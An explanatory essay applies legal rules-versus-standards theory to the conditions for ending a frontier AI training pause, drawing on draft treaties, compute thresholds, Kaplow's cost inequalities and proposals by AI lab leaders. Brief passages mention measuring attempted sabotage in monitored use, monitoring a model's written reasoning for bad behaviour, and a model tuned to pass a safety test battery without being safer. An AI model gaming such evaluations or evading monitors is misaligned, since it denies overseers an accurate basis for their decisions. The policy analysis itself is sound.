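# Rules or Standards for Resuming Frontier AI Training: Decision Frequency, the Cost of Writing Rules, and the Cost of Errors

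## What has to be decided when an AI pause ends, and what are rules and standards?

A pause on frontier AI training is a temporary halt to training the most capable AI systems, or a temporary cap on the scale of that training. During training, developers run large amounts of data through a model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Training the largest systems takes thousands of specialised chips. States could agree on a pause by treaty, a legislature could enact one, and a company can impose one on itself. Most people who propose a pause believe that nobody yet knows how to keep systems far more capable than today's under control, and that researchers need time to find out.

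Unlike a permanent ban, a pause needs a plan for how it ends, because someone eventually has to decide, on some basis, that training may resume. That basis is the resumption condition, meaning whatever the parties require before they lift or loosen the pause. It might be a date, a test result, a vote or a committee's finding. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that little attention has gone to how such agreements end, because the first proposals concentrated on the restrictions.

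The people who draft that condition can write a precise test now, so that officials later only have to check whether somebody has met it. Or they can write something general, such as "when it is safe", and leave a decision-maker to work out what that means when the time comes. Legal scholars have long studied this choice, and lawyers call the first option a rule and the second a standard. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an influential economic analysis of legal commands in general, compares what the two forms cost to write and use, and how each affects the way people behave. An AI pause is an unusual case for this analysis because the decision to resume may come up only a few times, a wrong decision could be catastrophic, and the evidence behind it changes within months.

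### What a pause restricts

Detailed proposals for a pause usually limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Compute is a measurable proxy for the danger, which people cannot measure. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour it because training a frontier model requires a great deal of it, and because regulators can count it and step in before a dangerous system exists. They rejected tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger because such tests miss the kinds of failure that nobody has anticipated.

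*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers regard superhuman AI as an extinction risk. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is a little below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP). Scher and colleagues would have preferred to cap capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They add that treaties often contain numerical caps because numbers prevent disputes over what words mean. In 1974, for example, the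 United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

A compute threshold can determine when a pause starts, but it is harder to write a numerical rule for ending one. A run of 10^25 FLOP is the same size in 2026 as in 2036. If it is too dangerous in 2026 and acceptable in 2036, that is because people have learned more about controlling the resulting model and are better prepared for it, and a count of operations measures neither. The count also becomes more misleading over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by two-thirds each year. The drafters of a resumption condition therefore need to rely on another measure or on judgment.

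### When a law gets its content

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content *ex ante*, before people act, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content *ex post*, after they have acted. Speed limits are the usual example. If the limit is 55 miles an hour, a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. If drivers must simply keep to a reasonable speed, the court also has to decide what was reasonable on that road on that day. The legislature decides how fast is too fast once under the rule, whereas courts decide it case by case under the standard. Which approach costs less depends largely on how many cases there are.

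Kaplow's account of timing needs adjusting before it applies to a pause. A traffic court judges a drive that has already happened, whereas a body that lifts a pause judges training that has not yet begun, much as a licensing authority would. By then, however, the preparation has already happened. Laboratories have spent years on one line of safety research rather than another, companies have built data centres or held off, and governments have decided whether to stay in the treaty. Under a rule, they made these choices knowing which test would be applied, whereas under a standard they had to guess.

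The difference between rules and standards is also a matter of degree, and depends on how much of a condition's content the drafters settled beforehand and how much they left for later. Hardly any rule settles everything. If a treaty requires a score of 90 on a named test, officials may still have to decide whether a model has passed when its training data included the test questions. A standard also settles some things in advance. A panel that must look for "unacceptable risk" knows at least that it should consider risk rather than which country stands to profit. Standards also become more specific with use, because applicants can learn from each reasoned decision something about what the decision-maker will accept.

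### Detail and authority are separate choices

Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. People often confuse the two, thinking of rules as crude and standards as subtle. But a rule can have fifty measured conditions and a page of exceptions, and a panel with a broad mandate can base its decision on a single chart. Kaplow uses this distinction to clarify the familiar worry that rules cover too much or too little. If a critic compares a one-line rule with a panel that weighs everything and finds that the panel makes fewer mistakes, the improvement may come entirely from the extra detail rather than from deciding later.

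The choice of who decides is separate from the choice between rules and standards, since experts can write rules and heads of government can apply standards. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a single technical body uses both. It enforces the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which is a matter of counting, and writes a rule of its own by keeping a whitelist of training techniques that developers may use. If a permitted run shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, the body can also order a pause "until it deems it safe for the training run to proceed", which is a nearly pure standard for resumption.

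Who decides matters a good deal for other reasons, such as trust between rival states. In the draft, the United States and China can each veto what the technical body does. But we can know who decides without knowing how much has been fixed in advance.

### A treaty with three possible endings

A hypothetical treaty lets us vary one thing at a time. Suppose the major powers cap training at 10^24 FLOP and agree to raise the cap to 10^26 once a resumption condition holds. The 10^24 cap comes from Scher and colleagues' draft, and the other numbers are invented for illustration. The condition could take any of three forms.

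- **The simple rule.** The cap rises when a model that a developer has trained under the cap scores at least 90 out of 100 on a named battery of safety tests.
- **The complex rule.** The cap rises when sixty measured conditions all hold. Among them are minimum scores on several test batteries, a number of hours for which hired attackers must fail to break a model's safeguards, a maximum rate of attempted sabotage in monitored use, and a minimum share of the world's AI chips in an international register.
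- **The standard.** The cap rises when a panel of scientists, whom the parties appoint, finds that training above 10^24 FLOP can proceed without unacceptable risk.

Both rules are set when the agreement is signed, but they differ in how detailed they are. The complex rule and the standard can use the same evidence, since the panel can also ask for all sixty measurements. They differ in when somebody decides how much each measurement counts. Under the complex rule, the negotiators decide this when they sign, and a competent clerk can apply the result. Under the standard, the panel decides when the pause ends, using whatever people have learned in the meantime.

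The parties could also have the panel certify the score of 90, and they would still have a rule.

### Where existing proposals fall

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched in October 2025, had 71,390 signatories by July 2026. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" two conditions hold. There must be "strong public buy-in", and scientists must broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable. Superintelligence is a narrower target than frontier training as a whole: Hardin (2026), in the institute's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In the same release, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, describes the proposal as "not a ban or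 even a moratorium in the usual sense", but as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Both conditions are close to the standard end of the scale. The signatories do not specify which scientists count, or whether dissent from a tenth of them would prevent a consensus. They also name nobody to declare that a consensus exists, so the Statement is more open than the invented standard above, which has a panel. The wording also leaves a logical gap, because "not lifted before" makes the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. A government could agree that both had been met and still keep the prohibition.

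Either condition could be made more like a rule. A treaty might define public buy-in as 60 per cent support in two successive surveys. The institute has already polled Americans, and 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Under such a rule, the dispute would probably shift to the wording of the survey question. The Statement's looseness is also useful. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed it, but they seem unlikely to agree on a specific set of tests.

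Scher and colleagues give more detail, but their criteria are not much closer to a rule. They intend their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest what might show this. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would have "a years-long track record" of solving its problems. There would be "an established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), "strong misuse and proliferation controls", and a globally monitored development project that proceeds "with due caution". World leaders might also want progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues present all this as open to debate.

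The list is a detailed standard, though people who associate detail with rules may mistake it for a complex rule. Nearly every item depends on a word that somebody will have to interpret later, such as *strong*, *established* or *due*. "Years-long" comes closest to a number. An official could check whether a global project exists, but not whether it is cautious enough.

The draft treaty's articles on duration and revision are looser than the list of suggested conditions, which neither article repeats. The agreement has unlimited duration. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can revise it by consensus, and the technical body can change the compute thresholds subject to either country's veto. Legally, the cap would rise when Washington and Beijing agreed that it should, and the list would be advice to them. The draft specifies who decides but leaves the grounds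 for the decision almost entirely open. This fits poorly with Scher and colleagues' case for numerical caps. If qualitative words invite disputes when a pause begins, they will also invite them when it ends, and by then each side may have a great deal to gain from its own reading.

### Two ways to get the ending wrong

Any resumption condition can fail in two ways. It can allow an *unsafe resumption*, in which training restarts when it is not safe, or cause *needless delay*, in which training stays halted when it would be safe to restart. "Safe" here means that the parties would accept the risk if they knew all the facts. If it meant free of all risk, no pause would ever end. A resumption can therefore be unsafe even if nothing goes wrong afterwards, and a delay can be needless even if everybody had good reason at the time to wait.

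The simple rule could allow an unsafe resumption if a developer had tuned a model to the test battery and it scored 93 without being any safer. A panel applying the standard could delay needlessly if its members feared the blame for a disaster more than the blame for a lost decade. Needless delay is also dangerous, because every extra year of pause gives a covert project more time to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh that risk against the risk of ending the agreement.

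Legal writers call a law over-inclusive when it covers conduct that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive when it misses conduct that it ought to cover. In ending a pause, "over-inclusive" can describe either of two opposite errors, depending on whether it is applied to the pause or to the condition for resuming training. The pause forbids training in order to prevent dangerous training, so it is over-inclusive if it continues to forbid safe training (needless delay). The resumption condition permits training on the understanding that the training is safe, so it is over-inclusive if it permits dangerous training (unsafe resumption).

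| What happens | As a fault in the pause | As a fault in the permission to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe resumption | under-inclusive | over-inclusive |
| Needless delay | over-inclusive | under-inclusive |

"False positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous in the same way, because one person may think of a battery of evaluations as a test for danger and another as a test for safety. Readers told that a simple rule "tends to be over-inclusive" cannot draw any conclusion about risk unless they know whether the writer means that it prohibits too much or permits too much.

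A single decision can also make both errors. If the parties raise the cap to 10^26 FLOP, they may allow a dangerous general-purpose model at 10^25 while still blocking a harmless medical one at 10^27. Scher and colleagues address the second error by letting the technical body exempt larger runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An exemption depends on whether the head of that body deems the activity safe, which is again a standard.

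## When is it cheaper to write a rule than to apply a standard?

A legislature settles the content of a rule once, while courts settle the content of a standard case by case. Under a standard, lawyers also have to try to predict the court's answer for every client who asks. One way to choose between a rule and a standard is to add up the cost of all this work under each and pick the one with the lower total.

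The economist Isaac Ehrlich and the law professor Richard Posner made an early attempt to compare these costs in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) credits them and the legal scholar Colin Diver with several points in his 1992 article, particularly on how rules and standards affect legal costs and people's behaviour. Kaplow defines the difference between rules and standards purely by when a law gets its content, so he can hold everything else about the law constant and compare costs alone.

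### Where the costs fall

In Kaplow's model, lawmakers promulgate a law, people then choose how to act, and an adjudicator later enforces the law against some of them. His running example is the disposal of dangerous chemicals. A rule might list the substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid the release of "hazardous substances" and leave the courts to decide which substances are hazardous.

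A rule costs more to promulgate than a standard. To publish a list of harmful substances, the government must first study which ones do harm and in what concentrations, and under a standard it can skip those studies, at least at first. But a rule is cheaper for people deciding how to act. The owner of a small workshop can look up a solvent on a list in a few minutes, but to predict how a court would classify it she may need a laboratory and a lawyer. What she spends to find out is her advice cost, and she may decide that it isn't worth paying. Enforcement is also cheaper under a rule, because the court only has to check whether the solvent is on the list instead of hearing experts on toxicity. The expense of deciding the case is the application cost, which Kaplow calls enforcement cost.

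Lawmakers pay the promulgation cost once, but advice and application costs recur with each firm that seeks advice and each case that reaches court. Kaplow therefore expects rules to be better for common conduct and standards for rare conduct. For example, thousands of small businesses handle dry-cleaning and automotive fluids. Few could determine the fluids' effects on their own, and if they all tried, they would pay for the same research thousands of times, and courts would repeat it in each case. For a rarely used chemical, most of the situations a detailed rule would cover may never arise, in which case the money spent writing it would be wasted.

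The number of court cases is a poor measure of how common the conduct is. A good rule may lead many firms to comply at little cost, so that almost none of them end up in court. Cases can also be few because harm is unlikely or goes undetected, or because the parties settle. On the other hand, courts hear many negligence claims, and some arise from situations so unusual that no legislature could have usefully written a rule for them.

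### The break-even point

In an appendix to the 1992 article, Kaplow expresses the comparison in symbols. The three costs are differences between the two forms, not totals:

- *k* is the extra cost of promulgating a rule rather than a standard.
- *e* is the extra cost of each proceeding under a standard rather than a rule.
- *c* is the extra cost, for each person who takes advice, of getting it about a standard rather than a rule.
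- *n* is the number of people or firms whose conduct the law covers.
- *p* is the probability that any one of them ends up in a proceeding.

The expected number of proceedings is therefore *np*.

Suppose first that nobody takes legal advice under either form. People then behave the same way whichever form the legislature chooses, since they know equally little about what it requires, and only the legal costs differ. The rule costs *k* more to write and saves *e* in each of *np* proceedings. It is the more expensive form when

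*k* > *npe*.

If everybody takes advice under both forms, behaviour is again the same, this time because everybody knows what the law requires. But under the standard each of the *n* people pays *c* more to find out. The rule is now the more expensive form only when

*k* > *nc* + *npe*.

The value of *p* may differ between these two situations. In *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, Eric Posner (1997) restates the model in words and notes that the number of accidents depends on how much care people take, and that people who know the law may take more care or less. The bigger difference is that the total cost of advice, *nc*, doesn't depend on proceedings. Lawmakers who think of a subject as rare because it seldom reaches the courts may overlook this cost.

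Suppose a regulator would have to spend $9 million more to write a detailed rule on disposing of an industrial solvent than to forbid "unsafe disposal", and that each proceeding would cost $3 million more under the standard than under the rule. If nobody takes legal advice, the two cost the same at three expected proceedings. The standard is cheaper if fewer are expected, and the rule is cheaper if more are. Three expected proceedings could come from three firms that are certain to end up in court or from 300 firms that each have a one per cent chance of it.

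Now suppose 20 firms use the solvent and each would spend $0.5 million more on advice under the standard. The extra advice would cost $10 million, which is $1 million more than the extra cost of writing the rule, so the rule is cheaper even if no case reaches a court. With 12 firms, the extra advice would cost $6 million, and one expected proceeding would be enough to cover the remaining $3 million.

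A regulator who looked only at public budgets would compare $9 million for the rule with perhaps no court cases under the standard, and would choose the standard. Kaplow cites Diver's concern that regulators focus more on their own costs than on private ones. If they do, we should expect too few rules on subjects that generate a lot of legal advice but little litigation.

### When people learn rules but not standards

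People will often find it worthwhile to look up a rule but not to predict how a standard will be applied. As Posner points out, anyone can consult a statute, whereas predicting how a court will apply a standard means studying and interpreting case law. If people inform themselves only under a rule, they will behave differently under rules and standards, so comparing legal costs is not enough. Under a rule, some firms will continue a harmless activity that they would otherwise have given up for fear of being sued, and others will stop a harmful one that they would otherwise have wrongly thought was legal.

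To include this, let *b* be the average gain per person from better conduct, after subtracting what the person spends on learning the rule. (The symbol is not Kaplow's.) If the chance of a proceeding stays the same, the rule is the more expensive form when

*k* > *nb* + *npe*.

This is the inequality for people who always take advice, with *b* in place of *c*. If better conduct also means fewer proceedings, the rule does even better, because society saves the full cost of each proceeding avoided, not just the difference *e*.

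*b* would be negative if people spent more on learning the rule than society gains from their knowing it. In the simplest setting, this can't happen. Kaplow finds that private and social incentives to become informed coincide when people must pay for all the harm they cause, however careful they were, and courts make no predictable errors. People may buy too much or too little advice under a negligence rule, where they pay only if they took too little care, or if they misjudge what the information is worth.

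Any real population will be a mixture, so the lawmaker needs to know roughly what fraction falls into each group. Suppose that of the 20 solvent users, six take advice under either a rule or a standard, six take it only under a rule and gain $0.4 million each, and eight never take it. The rule saves $3 million in advice and produces $2.4 million in benefits from better conduct. That leaves $3.6 million of its extra cost to recover, which takes 1.2 expected proceedings.

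Kaplow's point about behaviour also applies when a judge draws finer distinctions than any list. Those distinctions only influence people who foresaw them. If the workshop owner couldn't predict that the court would treat her solvent differently in cold weather, the distinction couldn't change what she poured down the drain.

### When the first decision becomes a precedent

The inequalities include *e* for every proceeding under a standard, which assumes that each court decides the question afresh. In many legal systems, however, courts follow earlier decisions. If the first court finds that the solvent is hazardous above a certain concentration and later courts adopt the finding, the standard becomes a rule on that point. Kaplow describes precedent as converting standards into rules in this way, though the conversion may be only partial.

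Suppose nobody takes advice and the first case settles the question completely. The extra application cost is then $3 million in total, however many cases follow, and a rule that costs $9 million more to write never pays for itself through cheaper proceedings. But these figures understate the cost of the standard. A court whose decision will bind hundreds of later cases ought to study the question about as thoroughly as a regulator would, and Kaplow observes that someone still bears the cost of formulating the law when the precedent is set. Even if the first case costs the full $9 million, the standard has an advantage in public spending, because the money is spent later, or never if no case arises.

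The argument for writing the rule at the start then depends on what firms do before the first decision, when they either pay for uncertain advice or act without it. If the 20 firms each spend their extra $0.5 million while they wait, the rule is again cheaper, and much cheaper if a case arises.

Kaplow doubts that lawmakers should wait for cases once they have identified the question, which they have sometimes done decades before a court answers it. Waiting can bring new information, but many courts announce precedents knowing little more than people knew at the outset, and a commissioned study could have supplied many data points rather than the one a lawsuit supplies. Lawmakers can also revise a rule if they learn something later. A party can shorten the wait by asking for a legal decision before it starts the activity, which William Landes and Richard Posner call anticipatory adjudication.

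Precedent is least useful where cases are rare. If only one case ever arises, there are no later decisions for the first to make cheaper. Several cases help only if they resemble one another. According to Posner, courts derive a rule from earlier decisions when those decisions contain similar reasoning about recurring facts, and fall back on a standard when the decisions are sparse or inconsistent. A standard that courts apply to a few dissimilar disputes may therefore never become a rule.

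### Would the court reach the legislature's answer?

All of these calculations compare a rule and a standard with the same content, so the regulator who studied the solvent in advance and the court that heard the experts afterwards would prohibit the same discharges. If the two would decide differently, the comparison should also include the value of the better decision, which can easily exceed the legal costs. For example, if the court's prohibition would prevent $2 million more harm than the regulator's at each of the 20 firms, provided firms could foresee it, the added benefit would be $40 million, more than four times the $9 million difference in drafting costs.

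Kaplow himself gives a reason to expect the content of rules and standards to differ. The effort a legal question deserves depends on how many cases the answer will govern. A rule for thousands of businesses justifies expensive expert studies that nobody would commission for one ordinary negligence claim. For common conduct, rules will therefore often be more refined than standards as courts actually apply them, which is part of his answer to the complaint that rules are over- and under-inclusive. By the same reasoning, a regulator has little reason to work hard on a rule that may never apply, whereas a court has good reason to work hard on a large and unusual dispute.

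Politics can also affect whether legislators choose a rule or a standard. Posner suggests that they may enact standards on controversial subjects so that the courts take the blame for the answer. He would expect traffic regulations and tax codes to be written as rules, and laws on abortion or affirmative action as standards. If he is right, some legislatures choose a standard because they cannot agree on a rule. In those cases, there is no rule for the model to compare with the standard.

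Posner's main objection is that nobody could supply the numbers the model needs. A legislature would have to estimate the cost of writing the rule, the cost of each proceeding, the price of advice, the harm from an accident, and the chance of an accident among people who know the law and among people who don't. If it held hearings broad enough to produce all these figures, it would also learn what the law should require, and might as well enact that as a rule. Legislatures would then never issue standards. If it held narrow hearings only to choose between a rule and a standard, it would first have to decide whether those hearings were worth their cost, and before that whether it was worth investigating whether to hold them, and so on. In practice, he says, legislatures mostly copy earlier laws and courts reason from similar cases.

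Posner does not regard this as a flaw in Kaplow's logic. Any theory of how to reduce the effort of making decisions has the same difficulty, because applying the theory also requires decisions. He even accepts that imitation might lead to the results Kaplow recommends, if legislatures revise the laws that visibly fail and copy the ones that survive.

The objection seems strongest near the break-even point. Finding out how toxic a solvent is may take years of research, but finding out that only two firms use it takes a few phone calls. If there are only two users, neither likely to be sued, a regulator can see that a $9 million rule is a poor investment without knowing any toxicology. If there are 20,000, it can see about as easily that the rule is a good one. A legislature needs the full set of estimates only when rough ones don't show whether the rule is worth writing.

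Posner raises another cost that the inequalities leave out. When people can't tell what a standard requires, they may do more than it requires to look like the kind of person a court would approve of. His example, taken from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, is motorcycle helmets in the Soviet Union. At first only Western factories made helmets, and official propaganda attacked people who wore them. No law banned helmets, but riders began wearing them only at night. Posner concludes that a standard may be a poor choice even for rare conduct with few proceedings, because it may cause overcompliance.

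The size of this effect is hard to judge, and Posner calls his points speculative. In the literature that Kaplow surveys, uncertainty about a negligence standard tends to make people too careful, because a little extra care can free them from liability altogether. Defensive medicine, in which doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits, may be an example. But enough uncertainty can make people less careful than they should be.

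### When only the firms know what compliance costs

Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, also question what they read as Kaplow's assumption that the cost of complying with a law is public information, which a lawmaker or court can pay to obtain. Often only the firm knows this cost. A regulator who writes a rule then has to guess it, while one who waits can learn about it from what firms do.

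Their example is bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses. More capital makes the whole banking system safer, but banks hold too little because they don't receive that wider benefit. The regulator must set a single requirement, high or low, for all banks. High capital is worth its cost at only some banks, and the regulator doesn't know how many. Under a rule, the regulator announces the requirement first, based on its best guess. Under a standard, it tells banks to take due care, watches how much capital they build up, and then announces the requirement, so banks that guessed wrong must pay to adjust.

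In one numerical example with many small banks, high capital at any one bank is worth 0.5 to everyone else. It costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1, and a bank that has to change its capital later pays another 0.05. The share of low-cost banks is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100 per cent. The average cost of compliance is 0.55, slightly more than the benefit, so the best rule requires nothing and produces no gain. Under the standard, low-cost banks build up capital at once and high-cost banks wait, so the regulator can see how many there are of each. It imposes the high requirement only if more than 55 per cent of banks have built up capital. The expected gain is 0.076 per bank, after subtracting the adjustment costs of banks that guessed wrong.

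The more uncertain the regulator is at the start, the more it gains by waiting. When Kotowski and colleagues make an even mix of banks more likely and lopsided mixes less likely, the gain from the standard falls to 0.046. The gain also depends on the cost of adjustment. If adjusting costs more than a low-cost bank would pay to comply from the start, all the banks make the same initial choice, the regulator learns nothing, and the best rule does at least as well as the standard.

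A single large bank changes the problem because it knows that the regulator is watching it in particular. In the basic model, its first move never reveals its costs. If adjustment is expensive, the bank can hold little capital and count on the regulator not to force a change, which would by then cost more than it was worth. Suppose high capital is worth 0.75, the compliance costs are as before, and the bank has an 80 per cent chance of having low costs. The model's formulas then give a rule that requires high capital an expected value of 0.47. They give a standard a value of zero once adjustment costs more than 0.65, because the bank never builds up capital and the regulator never forces it to.

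The standard can still outperform the rule for a single bank when adjustment costs are moderate. The bank then builds up capital to avoid being ordered to do so later. The regulator can respond with a lax requirement, knowing that only a high-cost bank will find it worth paying to scale back.

Kotowski and colleagues leave out the costs of public information, so *k*, *e* and *c* do not appear in their model. Their results have to be weighed alongside Kaplow's, and the two can conflict when there are few firms. In Kaplow's inequalities, a small *n* favours a standard because a rule would save money for only a few people. In the banking model, a small *n* can count against a standard because each firm is large enough to influence the requirement by its own conduct. Kotowski and colleagues suggest that a mixture may often be best, such as a rule that excludes the lowest level of care and a standard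 for choosing later among the rest.

### Decisions about future conduct

Kaplow notes that the analysis changes for decisions about future conduct, such as licences and injunctions. A licence applicant gets a definite answer before acting under either a rule or a standard, so it matters less whether she could have predicted the answer, and the distinction between settling the law beforehand and afterwards may not matter. Precision in the decision becomes more valuable because the decision directly controls what happens next. Officials can still save money by settling a whole class of applications at once instead of considering the same question each time. The original analysis still applies to the extent that applicants' expectations about the decision affect what they do before it is made.

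## How often would a decision to resume be made?

The number of decisions to resume training depends on how the pause is designed. A treaty could end all at once, raise its cap in steps, or require officials to approve each large training run, so there might be one decision, or five, or sixty. Kaplow would seem to favor a standard for a decision made only once, because a rule for it would be used a single time, while a rule on dry-cleaning fluids applies to thousands of shops. But Kaplow's measure of frequency also includes everyone who plans around a law, and a pause would affect many people's plans even if it ended only once.

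Kaplow did not have AI in mind, and the dollar figures that follow are illustrations rather than estimates.

### One end to a global pause

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, favours the kind of pause that might end only once. He wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the slowdown must last many years to make the risk very small.

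If such a pause is certain to end in exactly one decision, the expected number of proceedings in Kaplow's inequality is one. A rule then costs more than a standard only if *k*, the extra cost of writing the rule, is greater than *e*, the extra cost of deciding one case under a standard. Most of *k* would be the cost of finding out what evidence would show that training is safe, and most of *e* would be the cost of finding out the same thing later. If the research is the same either way, *k* equals *e*, so rarity removes a rule's usual advantage without making a standard cheaper.

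The case for a standard needs a further reason, which could be that the decision to resume may never arise. A major power might leave the treaty, a covert project might make the pause pointless, or the parties might decide to keep the prohibition for good. Suppose the research costs $300 million whenever it is done, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the pause lasts long enough for anyone to consider lifting it. A rule requires the research upfront, so it costs $300 million for certain, while a standard has an expected cost of $180 million. Even if the decision is certain to come, delaying the spending reduces its present cost. At 3 per cent interest, $300 million spent in ten years is equivalent to about $223 million now. But these savings are tiny compared with the harm that a wrong decision could do, so it would be odd to choose between a rule and a standard because of them.

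A pause that ends once may also require more than one decision, because the answer can be "not yet". A panel that meets every year and lifts the pause in the tenth has made ten very similar decisions, each on the same question with newer evidence. Kaplow remarks that even a dozen similar cases may justify a rule, and ten annual reviews come close to that. But a panel that followed its own precedents would save some of the expense of deciding afresh each time. Repeated reviews also create more chances for a misleading result to end the pause.

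Lifland's plan also calls for resuming development if negotiations fail and China seems determined to race to superintelligence, but as slowly as possible without losing to China. That decision depends on what a rival is doing, so a rule that covered only safety test results would not settle it.

### Raising the cap in steps

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed something closer to a series of caps. *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (Exame, 2026) reports that he wants AI developers to agree on a common ceiling for their models' capabilities. They would also agree on how to measure progress and on what they must demonstrate before anyone goes above the ceiling.

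One measure he suggests is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI measured the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code, where a lower score means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they would be.

He does not propose a number of steps, but his figures show how much it depends on the step size the drafters choose. If developers had agreed to stop and present new evidence each time the score fell by another 0.08, the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they would have stopped at 0.83 and 0.75 before reaching the range that concerns him. With steps half as large, they would have stopped five times.

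More steps strengthen the case for a rule only if the steps are alike. Kaplow counts cases together when the same legal content would settle them. Suppose a treaty has four steps. If one set of tests suits all four, the parties pay for one study and save *e* on each of four decisions. If the models at each step can do new things and need new tests, a rule for the whole series requires four studies. *k* is then about four times as large, so the parties are again comparing the cost of one study with the saving on one decision.

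Pachocki's uncertainty suggests that the steps would differ in what matters most, the dangerous capabilities each model might have. Nobody can write a test today for a capability nobody has thought of. Other requirements, such as giving outside evaluators access or protecting a model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft, would change less from one step to the next. A rule could settle those for the whole series even if the parties left the question of dangerous capabilities open.

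The later increases in the cap may also never happen. If each increase has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, a treaty that reaches the first has a 51 per cent chance of reaching the fourth, so detailed conditions for the fourth would go unused about half the time.

### Approving each training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would involve far more decisions. He considers a pause on AI development infeasible and undesirable, but parts of his scheme could also be used to end one. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and again before using the model internally, and government agencies or licensed organisations would test models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest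 AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, adds that he would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Suppose six developers each want to start two frontier runs a year, and officials must approve every run. A detailed rule costs $300 million more to write than a standard, but each approval costs $25 million more under the standard. The rule pays for itself after 12 approvals, or one year. After five years and 60 approvals, it has saved $1.5 billion in application costs. The rule would still be cheaper over those five years if any one of these estimates were wrong by a factor of four.

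The runs would probably also be more alike than the steps in a rising cap, because several companies would be training models of similar size by similar methods at about the same time. A developer that changed its method would make its case less like the others. With only six applicants, each would know that its application might affect what officials require of everyone, like the single large bank in the model by Kotowski and colleagues.

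### Planning around the condition

A global pause that ended only once might involve a single decision to resume, but many organisations would pay for advice about it. AI developers, chip manufacturers, data-centre investors, funders of safety research and governments would all want to know when the decision would be made and what would lead to it.

If 40 such organisations each spent $2 million a year more on predicting a panel's decision than they would on reading a rule, they would spend an extra $640 million over an eight-year pause, more than twice the $300 million cost of writing the rule. In Kaplow's model, each person takes advice once. But during a long pause, people would have to update their predictions as the panel's membership and the science changed.

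The effect on research could matter more than the fees. Developers might have to show, to take one of Pachocki's examples, an alternative to today's systems for monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. A laboratory that knew this at the start of a pause could spend the pause building one. If the condition required only that training be safe, the laboratory would have to guess whether the panel would care about monitoring. Many people's work can depend on such a guess. UA.News reports that Anthropic, during a delay of its own, moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. If that many staff spent two years on evidence that a panel then disregarded, the pause might last two years longer.

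However, a condition can guide research well only if the people writing it know what researchers should look for, and early in a pause they may not. A rule that requires better monitoring could draw effort away from a method that would have worked better, while laboratories that are unsure what the panel wants may try several approaches. People also have to believe that the rule will stay in place. The United States and China could rewrite Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so developers would still have to predict what the two governments would do. The ability to plan around a condition is therefore a strong reason to choose a rule only when the parties know roughly what evidence they want and are unlikely to change their minds.

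### Approval before the act, or punishment after it

In Kaplow's example of chemical disposal, the law works mostly through fear of what a court may do afterwards. That fear would not be enough to deter a company from risking a catastrophe, because a court can take no more than the company has, and in the worst cases nobody would be left to sue. Suppose a training run has a 1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, and the company that wants to start it is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the expected penalty is at most $5 billion, so the company has a financial reason to go ahead if it expects to earn more than that.

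Officials therefore have to decide before training begins, which changes the costs. If every run requires approval, the chance of a proceeding, *p*, is one, so 300 training runs would produce 300 proceedings rather than the three expected from 300 solvent users. This strengthens the case for a rule whenever there are more than a handful of runs. A pause that is certain to end, and to end only once, requires one decision with or without prior approval.

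An applicant also gets its answer before it trains the model, but after it has spent money on data centres and research that it can't recover, so advice still matters.

The larger difficulty is that a company may know its model is dangerous when officials do not. A company that fears ruin has a reason to stop even then, but one that is applying for permission has a reason to keep quiet. Penalties can still help if they apply to conduct that officials can discover before any disaster, such as training without approval or falsifying test results.

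### The company pauses of 2026

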